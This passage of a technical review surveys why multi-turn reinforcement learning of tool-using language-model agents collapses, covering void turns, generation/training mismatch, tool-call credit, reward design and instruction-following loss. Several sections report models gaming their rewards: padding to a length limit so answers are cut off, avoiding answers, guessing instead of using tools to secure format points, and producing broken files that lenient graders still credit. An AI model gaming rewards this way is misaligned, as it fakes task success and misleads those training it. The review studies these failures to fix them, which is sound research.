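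Training went smoothly when the model had only one turn, but with several turns the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the tool output, which can differ greatly from the text the model saw in pretraining. The model's next turn continues from this unfamiliar text, so its choices become more random and it samples more low-probability tokens. Those tokens then become part of the context for the following turn. In a trajectory they plot, token probabilities are high in turn 1, improbable stretches appear in turns 2 and 3, and turn 4 is nonsense. Leaving the tool output out of the update, as Search-R1 does, can't prevent this, because the output still affects what the model writes next.

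Improbable tokens also produce larger gradients. For a sampled token $c$ that clipping has not removed, the gradient with respect to the model's scores for the vocabulary has a length proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_jP(j)^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the importance ratio, $A$ is the advantage and $P(j)$ is the policy's probability for token $j$. The square root is the length of the prediction error, as in the search-agent analysis. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this length is 99 times as large when the model samples the unlikely token as when it samples the likely one. The importance ratio can increase this effect because clipping puts no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative. A token whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 has a ratio of 10.

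### Discarding trajectories with void turns

Xue and colleagues define a void turn as one that contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. It may consist of half-finished code or repetitive text, or it may end too soon because the model happened to sample the end marker. In one example, the model writes a void turn while working on a geometry problem, and its text is corrupted in that turn and afterwards.

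SimpleTIR leaves a trajectory out of the update if any of its turns is void. Xue and colleagues compared this with other ways of treating the same problem, taking each run's best score within 1,000 gradient steps:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn GRPO | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignoring the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Ignoring tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
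| Stopping at a void turn, but training on the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Discarding trajectories with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

A model trained without the code tool scored 22.1% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, so the tool gave no benefit under ordinary multi-turn training.

The results of the two token filters cast some doubt on the claim that improbable tokens are the root cause. If the large gradients from these tokens caused most of the damage, ignoring them should have helped much more. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune, and that the filters still penalize the good early turns of a trajectory that fails later.

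The run that ended trajectories at void turns supports the second part of that reply. It never generated the corrupted text that tends to follow a void turn, yet it scored only 26.1%, so most of the filter's benefit seems to come from not training on these trajectories. Void turns are rare in successful trajectories, so the filter mainly removes failures, as the mask did in the ALFWorld runs. Discarding the same number of failed trajectories without void turns would show whether the void turns themselves matter.

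The filter never directly penalizes a void turn, and a model that wrote one in nearly every trajectory would have few trajectories left to learn from. The filter may also help only where void turns are common. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) tested SimpleTIR on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which probably wrote fewer void turns. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 27.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 39.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.6% and 39.9% for multi-turn GRPO without the filter.

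### A change that averages hide

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that tool output destabilizes training. It measured the absolute logarithm of each token's probability ratio and tracked the 95th percentile separately for tokens written after tool output and tokens in text-only contexts. A 95th percentile of 0.7, for example, means that the probability of one token in 20 has changed by a factor of about two or more.

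Over training, this figure grew steadily after tool output but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. The change was not visible in loss, reward, entropy or average KL divergence. The growth mostly stopped when Microsoft restricted what the tools could return. This is the most useful result because it came from changing the suspected cause.

The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments were short and small, and they showed growing ratios rather than a collapse. The explanation also depends on what the post means by "reference policy", whose probability is the denominator of its ratio. If it means the original model, a large ratio doesn't enlarge a PPO or GRPO update, which divides by the probability under the policy that generated the batch. Still, logging the two kinds of context separately takes little effort, and an average over all tokens could easily hide the difference.

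### When generation and training software disagree

On the first update after generating a batch, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every importance ratio should be exactly 1, but in practice it isn't. Most teams generate text with one program, such as vLLM, which is built for speed, and calculate gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two programs add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives the same token slightly different probabilities even though the weights are the same.

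Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected this mismatch after four GRPO runs at ByteDance crashed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools, using 1,024 trajectories per step. Each run learned steadily for a while before its gradient norm exploded, and the usual remedies didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so their crashes can't have been caused by outdated data, which destabilized the ALFWorld runs. This is a good reason to look at the software, but the cause is inferred by elimination.

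The mismatch affects improbable tokens most. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, prove that if rounding changes each of the model's scores by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\big|\log p_{\text{train}}-\log p_{\text{gen}}\big|\le 2\epsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the token's probabilities in the two programs and $p$ is roughly the common value. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit is 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.099 for one with a probability of 0.01. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a compatible pattern, a shift in the token's log-odds that varies much less with the model's confidence than the probability ratio does.

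Sampling also creates a selection effect. If the generation program overestimates an improbable token, the model is more likely to write it, so the improbable tokens in a batch tend to get higher probabilities from the generation program than from the training program. Over a long output, these differences add up instead of cancelling. *Taming the Tail* reports that Liu and colleagues observed a large bias of this kind in practice.

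Ordinary rounding may not explain its size. In the formula that *Taming the Tail* derives, the typical bias per token is at most about $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rounding errors. With $\sigma=0.01$, that is 0.0002, and 1,000 such tokens change the probability of the whole output by only about 20%. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which most tokens differed by about 0.001, but a single token had a probability above 0.4 in generation and about 0.01 in training. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only part of the network processes each token, a small difference can send a token through a different part and change the result much more. But Qwen3-14B isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so this can't be the full explanation.

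This mismatch can distort the update for any improbable token, whether or not the token is related to format or tools. A closing tag with a probability of 0.99 is barely affected until something else lowers its probability, so the mismatch is more likely to speed up a loss of format than to start one. Tool use raises the risk if it leads to more improbable tokens, and it can also add a second mismatch. As Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains, some training loops turn the model's output into text to look for a tool call, then split the text into tokens again for the next turn. The new tokens sometimes differ from the originals, and the update then applies to tokens the model never wrote.

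### Training with the mismatch removed

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) directly tests the effect of this mismatch by comparing its own generation program, VeXact, with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. VeXact gives exactly the same probabilities as the training program, but is somewhat slower.

One comparison used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with the basic policy gradient and a single update per batch. The training reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. Another comparison used Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, while a vLLM run fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. VeXact runs with two more seeds were also stable.

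This is unusually strong evidence of a cause, because only the mismatch differed. But it covers single-response mathematics without tools, so it shows that the mismatch can ruin a run, not that it ruined the runs of Liu and colleagues.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on how the weights have changed during training, and that smaller updates limit it. The paper therefore disputes the idea that the mismatch is fixed numerical noise. If the mismatch damages the policy and a damaged policy has a larger mismatch, a run could be stable for hundreds of steps and then fail quickly.

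Teams that keep two programs can correct for the difference afterwards. The exact correction multiplies each trajectory's update by a ratio, the trajectory's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generation program. Li and Liu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, show that this removes the bias but that its variance can grow exponentially with length. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025) instead uses truncated importance sampling, which applies the ratio to each token and caps it. Liu and colleagues discard whole sequences on which the two programs disagree too much. The ALFWorld mask came from DeepSeek-V3.2's version of their method, so it may have helped partly by removing software mismatch.

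Capping the ratio was not enough in *Taming the Tail*'s test on Qwen3-14B-Base. The best result came from discarding mismatched data and barring tokens less than about 2.3 millionths as probable as the most likely token. This improved on the uncorrected run's best score by 26.55%. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratio and rejecting mismatched sequences together came close to matching the run without any mismatch.

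An average over a sequence can hide a large change in a single token, as with the ALFWorld mask. *LongCat-Next* found that some sequence-level corrections failed for this reason and filtered individual tokens instead.

### Well-formed calls that stop working

*When Credit Turns Against Tools*, published in November 2026, follows a decline in which the model kept calling its tool but the calls increasingly failed. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, with eight trajectories per problem:

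| Measurement | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with at least one call | 67.77% | 72.10% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.41% | 48.41% |
| Calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |

Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The model could still produce calls that the software recognised, so the decline was mainly in the quality of its tool use. A format-validity rate based only on the presence of tags would not have shown it.

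The proposed cause is the reward, which depends only on the final answer. In this version of GRPO, the mean and standard deviation count each trajectory's reward once for every turn. If the correct trajectories in a group have $M^+$ turns in total and the wrong ones have $M^-$, the advantages are

$$A^+=\sqrt{M^-/M^+}\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{M^+/M^-}$$

The tokens of tool calls get these advantages too. Let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong trajectories. The correct trajectories then contain $M^+d^+$ such tokens, with a total advantage of $M^+d^+A^+=\sqrt{M^+M^-}\,d^+$. The same step for the wrong trajectories gives $-\sqrt{M^+M^-}\,d^-$. Dividing the sum by the group's total number of tokens, $N$, gives the overall credit for tool calls:

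$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{\sqrt{M^+M^-}}{N}\,(d^+-d^-)$$

The credit is negative whenever wrong trajectories contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most trajectories are correct and every call runs.

For example, suppose two correct trajectories each make one tool call and two wrong ones each make three, with every call 100 tokens long and every trajectory ending in a separate answer turn. The correct trajectories have 4 turns in total and an advantage of 1.41, while the wrong ones have 8 turns and an advantage of −0.71. Summed over call tokens, the advantage is 200 × 1.41 ≈ 283 in the correct trajectories and 600 × −0.71 ≈ −424 in the wrong ones. Training therefore penalizes tool calls on balance, although half the trajectories succeeded.

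### How retries and length add to the penalty

Retries produce this imbalance. At step 500, the model made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time after its first call failed, but 11.9% of the time after it succeeded. Every trajectory ends with one turn that contains no call, so each retry raises the share of turns spent on calls. If the final answer is wrong, the penalty applies to both the failed call and the repaired one, so the model learns to avoid fixing its own bugs.

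The way the software averages the loss makes this worse. In this run, it averaged over all tokens in the batch, unlike the original GRPO objective. This gives long trajectories more weight, and the wrong ones tended to be longer. The overall credit for tool calls was negative in 80.8% of batches. With equal weight for each trajectory, it would have been negative in only 8.2% of the same batches. The study didn't train a model with equal weighting, which would be an easy way to test the explanation.

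The timing gives the explanation some support. Wrong trajectories already had more tool-call tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still rising, so the imbalance wasn't just a result of the decline. But the average gap during that period was only a fifth of its later size. As more calls failed, the model retried more, which would have widened the gap in any case.

Negative credit should also discourage tool use, but tool use rose slightly. One possible reason is that the study's prompts tell the model to use code at least once, so it was nearly certain to produce the tag that opens a call, and penalties have fairly little effect on near-certain tokens. They would have more effect on the tokens inside the program, which are less certain. The model would then keep opening calls but write worse code in them, though nobody has measured the effects on the tag and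 the code separately.

Some of the failures may involve length rather than bad code. After a failed first call, the model wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens, compared with 107 after a successful one. The study's other runs with this model limited each turn to 2,048 tokens. If the same limit applied here, many programs may have been cut off before they were finished, and those failures would count as format failures.

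### Correcting the credit for tool calls

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. First, when the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises all their advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example above, the average is −0.18, so calls in correct trajectories go from 1.41 to 1.59 and calls in wrong ones from −0.71 to −0.53. Second, it compares the rewards of trajectories with and without tool use, and adjusts the credit for the tags that open a call or an answer accordingly. Third, it keeps tool calls from correct trajectories and trains the model to imitate them, much as the alternating runs on the Berkeley leaderboard did with correct solutions.

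| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks (%) | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63 | 33.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90 | 43.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59 | 45.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61 | 15.17 |

The smallest Qwen model's success rate on WebShop rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one part of TACA lowered that model's mathematics average by about 3 points, so correcting the negative credit accounts for only part of the gain.

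These runs used a single training seed and the MATH problems, not the DAPO-Math set on which the decline occurred. The study reports that 86.28% of TACA's calls ran successfully, but it compares this with ReTool, another training method, whose model had almost stopped using the tool. Whether TACA would have prevented the original decline is therefore untested. Because TACA does not take into account whether the code ran, it still penalizes a working call in a wrong trajectory, though less heavily. Using the interpreter's success or error message in the reward would address this, but a model could then earn credit for trivial programs.

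### A separate advantage for each turn

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, blame a shared advantage for crashes in other environments. They trained Qwen models on WebShop and Sokoban, and several GRPO runs failed abruptly:

| Average reward | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
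| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop with reasoning, they tried to keep GRPO from crashing by no longer dividing by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more tasks with fewer trajectories each. The last change delayed the crash, and the other two had almost no effect. They conclude that the turns differ too much in difficulty to share one advantage, and that estimates from a few sampled trajectories are too noisy.

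The method treats a whole turn as one action. In the simplest case, a turn's advantage is the change in the value function's prediction of the final reward. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 at the start and 0.7 after a good search, and the agent then buys the wrong product and gets a reward of 0. The search has an advantage of +0.3 and the purchase −0.7, whereas GRPO would give both the same negative advantage. Clipping also applies to the whole turn, as in GSPO.

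Token-level PPO also avoided the crashes, so using a separate advantage for each turn can't explain why they were avoided, although it did improve the results on Sokoban. The two PPO methods share a learned value function. The comparison between GRPO and PPO is cleaner on Sokoban, where both used 16 trajectories per puzzle. On WebShop, PPO used one trajectory per task, so its batches also contained many more tasks.

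Training with a value function can collapse too, as PPO runs did in the RAGEN experiments and in the WebShop crash that C3 describes. That crash happened because the agent left reasoning blocks unfinished, and the WebShop crash in *Turn-PPO* also occurred only when Qwen3 wrote long reasoning. *Turn-PPO* doesn't report how many turns lacked a complete action, so its crashes could be format failures, poor shopping decisions or both.

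## Rewards under which leaving out the answer costs nothing

An agent's success rate can fall because its answers get worse or because it stops answering. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, a February 2026 study of Search-R1, measured the two separately. When agents were trained with an F1 reward, their scores fell because they stopped answering, while the answers they still gave stayed about as accurate. The study attributes this to the reward giving zero for both wrong and missing answers. Small penalties for missing answers did stabilize training, but this scoring can't be the whole cause, because training was stable with an exact-match reward, which also gives zero in both cases.

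### Search agents that stopped answering

The study kept Search-R1's training questions and search engine, and used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its prompt was shorter than the original and no longer required reasoning between think tags. Some runs used exact match as the reward and others used word overlap (F1).

Over the first 250 steps, the agents trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer than those trained on exact match. Training on F1 was also much less stable. When the overall score dropped sharply, the share of trajectories with an answer also dropped sharply, while the accuracy of the remaining answers hardly changed. This happened with both model sizes.

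The steady accuracy suggests that the agents left out answers to easy and hard questions alike, as one would expect from a format failure. If they had held back only when they were unsure, the remaining answers should have become more accurate. The study calls the behaviour "answer avoidance" and suggests that the model was avoiding the effort of complex reasoning, but nothing in the reward penalised effort.

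The reward also did not favour leaving out the answer. Suppose the model answers a question with probability $a$ and its answers earn $s$ on average. Its expected reward is $as$, which rises with $a$ whenever $s$ is above zero. Answering makes no difference only on questions that the model always gets wrong. Something else must first lower the probability of answering, perhaps the penalties on wrong trajectories, which also apply to their answer tags. Nothing then raises that probability again on the hardest questions.

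The exact-match runs support this reading. Exact match also gives zero to both missing and wrong answers, and it does so for more answers than F1, so it should give the model less incentive to answer. Yet these runs were stable with the same prompt and algorithm.

### Small penalties for omissions

The study then subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent made no search, and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

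$$R=\text{F1}-0.1\,\mathbf 1[\text{no search}]-0.1\,\mathbf 1[\text{no answer}]$$

The answer penalty strengthens the pull towards answering by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, for a question whose answers earn 0.5 on average. For a question that the model always gets wrong, the penalty raises the pull from 0 to 0.1.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match (%) | 7B, F1 (%) | 3B, exact match (%) | 3B, F1 (%) |
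|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

These are averages over seven question sets. The agents trained on F1 alone did worst, even when the test used F1. The agents trained with the penalties kept answering and scored highest on both measures.

For the larger model, the lead over the exact-match reward is only 0.7 points on the exact-match test, which could easily be due to chance. The study also introduced both penalties together and never added them to the exact-match reward, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the answer penalty. An agent could escape that penalty by writing any guess between the tags, but the higher scores show that the agents did more than this.

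### Overall accuracy as a product

If a scoring program counts unreadable answers as wrong, then

$$\text{overall accuracy}=\text{format rate}\times\text{accuracy of readable answers}$$

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, measured all three quantities in a single-reply task without tools. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the model included this line or answered correctly. They chose it to see what happens when a reward measures only how lawyerly a text looks.

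| Measurement on 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy of readable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Overall accuracy was 0.900 × 0.556, or about 0.50, before training and 0.109 × 0.657, or about 0.07, afterwards. If only the format rate had changed, overall accuracy would have fallen to 0.109 × 0.556, or about 0.06, so the missing answer lines account for the entire decline.

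On a smaller test set of 84 questions, overall accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. The average KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.007 at step 45, so a team monitoring it would probably have seen no reason to stop.

### How the length reward cut off the answer

The length part of the reward increased with word count up to about 308 words, but the model could write at most 256 tokens, or about 193 words judging by the trained model's responses. The model could therefore always earn more reward by writing until it hit the limit. Its average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and was exactly 256 at the end. Since the prompt put the answer last, the limit cut the text off before the model reached it.

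Writing the answer line barely lowers the reward, because its words count towards the length like any others. The model loses reward when it finishes early. Under the reward's settings, each extra word adds about 0.0045, so a response that ends 20 words before the limit loses about 0.09. This loss is small, but nothing in the reward offsets it.

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal policy under such a reward. The proof mainly shows that answering makes no difference, since two responses with the same length, citations and jargon get the same reward whether or not they contain an answer. Never answering comes out strictly better when the proof compares long responses without an answer to very short ones with an answer. The length limit is a better explanation of why the answers disappeared.

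They acknowledge that the model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that their data can't distinguish this from truncation. Rerunning the trained model with a higher length limit would help tell them apart. If the model then wrote its answer line, truncation would be the cause of the missing answers.

Sahoo and Shenk's suggested remedies include placing the answer first, capping the length reward at a length below what fits in the limit, and subtracting at least 0.5 when a response has no readable answer. That penalty is much larger than the 0.09 lost by finishing 20 words early, so it should work if the model still finishes some of its responses. Rewarding correctness would also help, but late in training a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about 2 points less than a typical response, so a short correct answer would need a bonus larger than that to compete. Sahoo and Shenk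 didn't test any of these changes.

### Weak evidence that legal ability survived

Sahoo and Shenk warn against relying on the rise in the accuracy of readable answers from 55.6% to 65.7%, which might suggest that the model's legal reasoning survived or improved. The trained model gave only about 35 readable answers, 23 of them correct, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On the smaller test set, the accuracy of readable answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with one correct answer out of five.

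The answered questions were also an unusual mix, with three of the 16 tasks supplying 24 of the 35 answers. If the model had kept its original accuracy on each task, this mix alone would have raised its overall accuracy from 55.6% to about 58%.

The model also had little ability to preserve, since random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The collapsed tool-calling model on the Berkeley leaderboard is a better example of a surviving skill, because Hao and colleagues could ask it for the same kind of call in another format. A comparable test here would append "Answer:" to each response and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

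### Points for correct formatting

Adding the format to the reward can teach a model to avoid its tools. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames and can request more from any part of the video before it answers. The model first learned the format from 2,392 examples, then trained with GRPO.

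When they added a format reward, the number of frame requests fell rapidly early in training. They explain that a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer makes guessing a safe way to earn points, because each frame request risks a format error that would reduce the reward to zero.

A made-up example shows how this depends on the size of the format reward. Suppose each turn has a 5% chance of a format error, which ends the trajectory. The model is right 30% of the time if it answers immediately and 45% of the time if it first uses a tool for three turns. The probability of avoiding format errors is 0.95 if it answers immediately and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815 if it uses the tool.

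| Reward, with 1 for a correct answer | Answer at once | Use the tool first |
|---|---|---|
| No separate format reward | 0.285 | 0.367 |
| 1 extra point for valid format | 1.235 | 1.181 |
| Penalty of 1 for broken format | 0.235 | 0.181 |
| Penalty of 0.1 for broken format | 0.280 | 0.348 |
| 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid format | 0.352 | 0.411 |

The numbers are expected rewards. When valid format earns a full point, the model scores higher by guessing, even though the tool makes its answers more accurate. A penalty of 1 for invalid format has the same effect, because the two schemes differ only by a constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In this example, any format reward or penalty above about 0.6 makes guessing the better choice.

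This helps reconcile the video agent's results with those of the search agents, whose penalties were only 0.1. The search agents also lost 0.1 if they didn't search, which directly discouraged guessing from memory. Dou's model couldn't avoid its much larger penalty by skipping the tool either, yet it collapsed, so penalizing omissions heavily doesn't guarantee that a model will keep answering.

He et al. dropped the format reward. An invalid action now just ended the trajectory, so the model could no longer earn a reward for a correct answer.

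They also tried rewarding tool use itself. A bonus for every trajectory that contained an action, whatever the outcome, led the model to repeat the same simple action or attempt several in one turn, and its reasoning turned into meaningless repetition. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct prevented this. But a bonus that grew with the number of turns made training collapse even when it was given only for correct answers.

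### Valid format as a condition for any reward

A reward can also require valid format before it gives credit for anything else. Tan, Li and colleagues used this approach in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (November 2026), a study of office assistants. They trained Gemma4-E4B-IT on tasks that require finished files, such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A larger Gemma model graded the files against a list of criteria.

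The assistant sometimes failed to build a valid file. For example, it might write Markdown, a plain-text format, and save it with the ending ".docx". The grader could still give partial credit for the text, so training could reinforce the broken file. Tan and colleagues therefore added an automatic check before grading:

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{valid file}]\times R_{\text{grade}}$$

Without the check, the training reward collapsed after step 40 and entropy surged. With it, entropy stayed stable and the reward kept rising.

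The comparison is useful evidence because it changed only the check, but it covers one model and one set of tasks. The proposed shortcut also explains only part of the collapse. If the assistant had merely found an easier way to earn credit, its reward should have risen or stayed level. Perhaps tolerating broken files let the outputs get worse until even a lenient grader gave them little credit. Tracking the share of valid files alongside the grades would show whether the files broke before the grades fell.

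A strict condition gives a nearly perfect file the same zero as gibberish. If every attempt fails the check, as in Dou's run, the rewards provide no signal. A strict condition therefore suits models that already produce the format at least some of the time.

### Stopping at the first error

Whether a trajectory continues after a format error also matters. In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries. The same model selects the relevant tables and columns, then writes the query, and it can use three tools to inspect the database.

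In early runs, the format often collapsed in one or both of these tasks. The model misused format tokens, made incorrect tool calls or fell into endless loops. Correcting for the mismatch between the generating and training policies did not prevent this, although similar corrections helped in other experiments.

Chen and colleagues found that when a trajectory was allowed to continue after an error, the model learned that errors were acceptable as long as the final answer was right. The household and shopping agents had the same problem, and Chen and colleagues made three changes in response.

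The first was a strict format check. It required every turn to contain a non-empty reasoning block and either a tool call or a final answer in a code block. A tool call had to be valid JSON with a real tool name and valid arguments, and the model could not repeat an identical call. Text after the final answer could take up at most half of the turn, to guard against endless explanations.

The second change was to stop the trajectory as soon as a turn fails the check. The model then never reaches the final answer, so it can't earn a reward for a trajectory that contains an error.

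The third was to mask the loss on the turns before the error. Suppose a trajectory has three good turns and then a broken tool call, with 200 tokens in each turn. Only the broken turn counts in the update, so training lowers the probability of 200 tokens instead of 800 and doesn't penalize the correctly placed tags in the first three turns. SimpleTIR, by contrast, excludes the broken turn from the update as well.

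The reward combines a format condition with a small consolation prize:

$$R=\max(R_{\text{task}},\,0.1F)+0.2\,L\,F$$

$F$ is 1 if the whole trajectory passes the format check and 0 otherwise. $L$ is a length penalty between −1 and 0, and negative totals count as zero. Leaving length aside, a correct query gets 1, or 1.1 if the model used tools. A wrong query in valid format gets 0.1, and a broken format gets 0. Because the formula takes the larger of the two terms, a correct query gets no extra points for its format. In the made-up example above, this scheme still favours using the tool. When every query in a group is wrong, the 0.1 still gives a signal about format if only some of the queries are in valid format.

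On BIRD, a benchmark for database queries, the run without the three changes collapsed, while the run with them kept improving. Both runs used a correction for mismatched policies, so this correction alone can't explain the difference. Because the comparison introduced all three changes together, it can't show whether stopping early, masking or the strict check contributed most to the difference.

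Stopping early also gives the model no practice in recovering from format errors, even though the finished system receives an error message when it makes one and may try again. The 8-billion-parameter model still answered 71.1% of BIRD's development questions correctly, so the lack of practice didn't prevent good results. It could matter more in long tasks, where at least one error is likely.

### Strict and relaxed validators

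*T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a strict validator, which checks outputs against the format rules, with a relaxed parser for agents on ALFWorld and WebShop. The validator requires exactly one opening and one closing tag for the reasoning and for the action, and it rejects characters from other languages. If an output fails, the parser looks for the first action field and executes whatever it contains. The trajectory continues, but its final reward is 0.1 lower.

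This keeps a harmless duplicate tag from ruining a long task. It also lets training reinforce a malformed turn that contributes to a success, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues tried to eliminate.

Wang and colleagues gave the same penalty to every method they compared, so their experiments don't measure its effect. Several of the established methods still became unstable with some random seeds, so the penalty isn't sufficient by itself. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful trajectories before reinforcement learning seems to have mattered more. It made the output format more accurate, and leaving it out lowered WebShop success from 81.6% to 61.3%. Formatting explains only part of that drop, since the examples also taught the model how to do the task. Too much fine-tuning weakened the model's reasoning, so Wang and colleagues limited it to five passes through the data.

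The choice of validator also changes what a format-validity rate can detect. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* prints outputs from a run with Search-R1's original prompt, which requires think tags. In one output from before the run collapsed, the model correctly said when the Jacksonville Jaguars had last made the playoffs, but it wrote four think blocks before its search and two more afterwards, one of them empty. A relaxed parser would have accepted this output, while a validator that allows only one block per turn would have rejected it.

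After the collapse, the model was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It found a passage with the date 1941, then repeated "1941" between think tags without giving an answer, even after a reminder of the format. The reference answer was 1939, so answering 1941 would have earned no reward. The reward may have encouraged the extra tags, since responses with more of them tended to receive higher rewards shortly before the collapse (a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run). A team that logged the results of both validators would have seen the strict rate fall while the relaxed rate was still high, and could have stepped in before the answers disappeared.

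## Loss of obedience to other instructions

A reward can check that an answer sits between the right tags while ignoring the prompt's other instructions, such as a word limit, a required language or a rule in the system message (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). Reinforcement learning sometimes weakens obedience to these instructions, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does. The clearest measured losses came from training base models to reason at length, while two large models trained in 2026 stayed obedient through several stages that did not reward obedience. When obedience falls, the reward often keeps rising, which distinguishes this problem from format collapse.

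### Rules attached to mathematics problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds rules to mathematics problems. Its 15 rules can be checked by a program and cover length, language and vocabulary, layout, and fixed text at the start or end of the response. A prompt might tell the model to use no commas, to answer in Chinese, or to finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?". Of the 420 prompts, a third contain one rule, a third two and a third three. The problems range from primary-school exercises to questions from the AIME competition.

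The strict score is the share of prompts on which the model obeys every rule. The partial score gives credit for each rule, so a response that obeys two of three rules scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.67 on the partial one. Neither score depends on whether the answer is right. Qwen3-14B, the best of 23 reasoning models, had a strict score of only 50.71%.

To test how training affects these scores, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT they used 18,000 correct solutions with long reasoning, written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and in one version they added 0.1 to the reward if the response contained the special tokens that mark reasoning. No reward depended on whether the response followed the MathIF rules.

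| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | Math-1.5B, strict | Math-7B, strict | 7B, partial | 7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| SFT | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 | 21.07 | 32.82 |
| GRPO | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| GRPO with format reward | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 | 32.50 | 24.80 |

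All numbers are percentages, and the last column is average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent drop in obedience. But after GRPO alone, three of the four models obeyed every rule on only two to eight fewer prompts out of 420, which could easily be chance. The exception, the general 7-billion-parameter model, obeyed every rule on 67 prompts before training, 44 after GRPO and 33 after SFT, so imitation (SFT) reduced its obedience more than reinforcement learning did.

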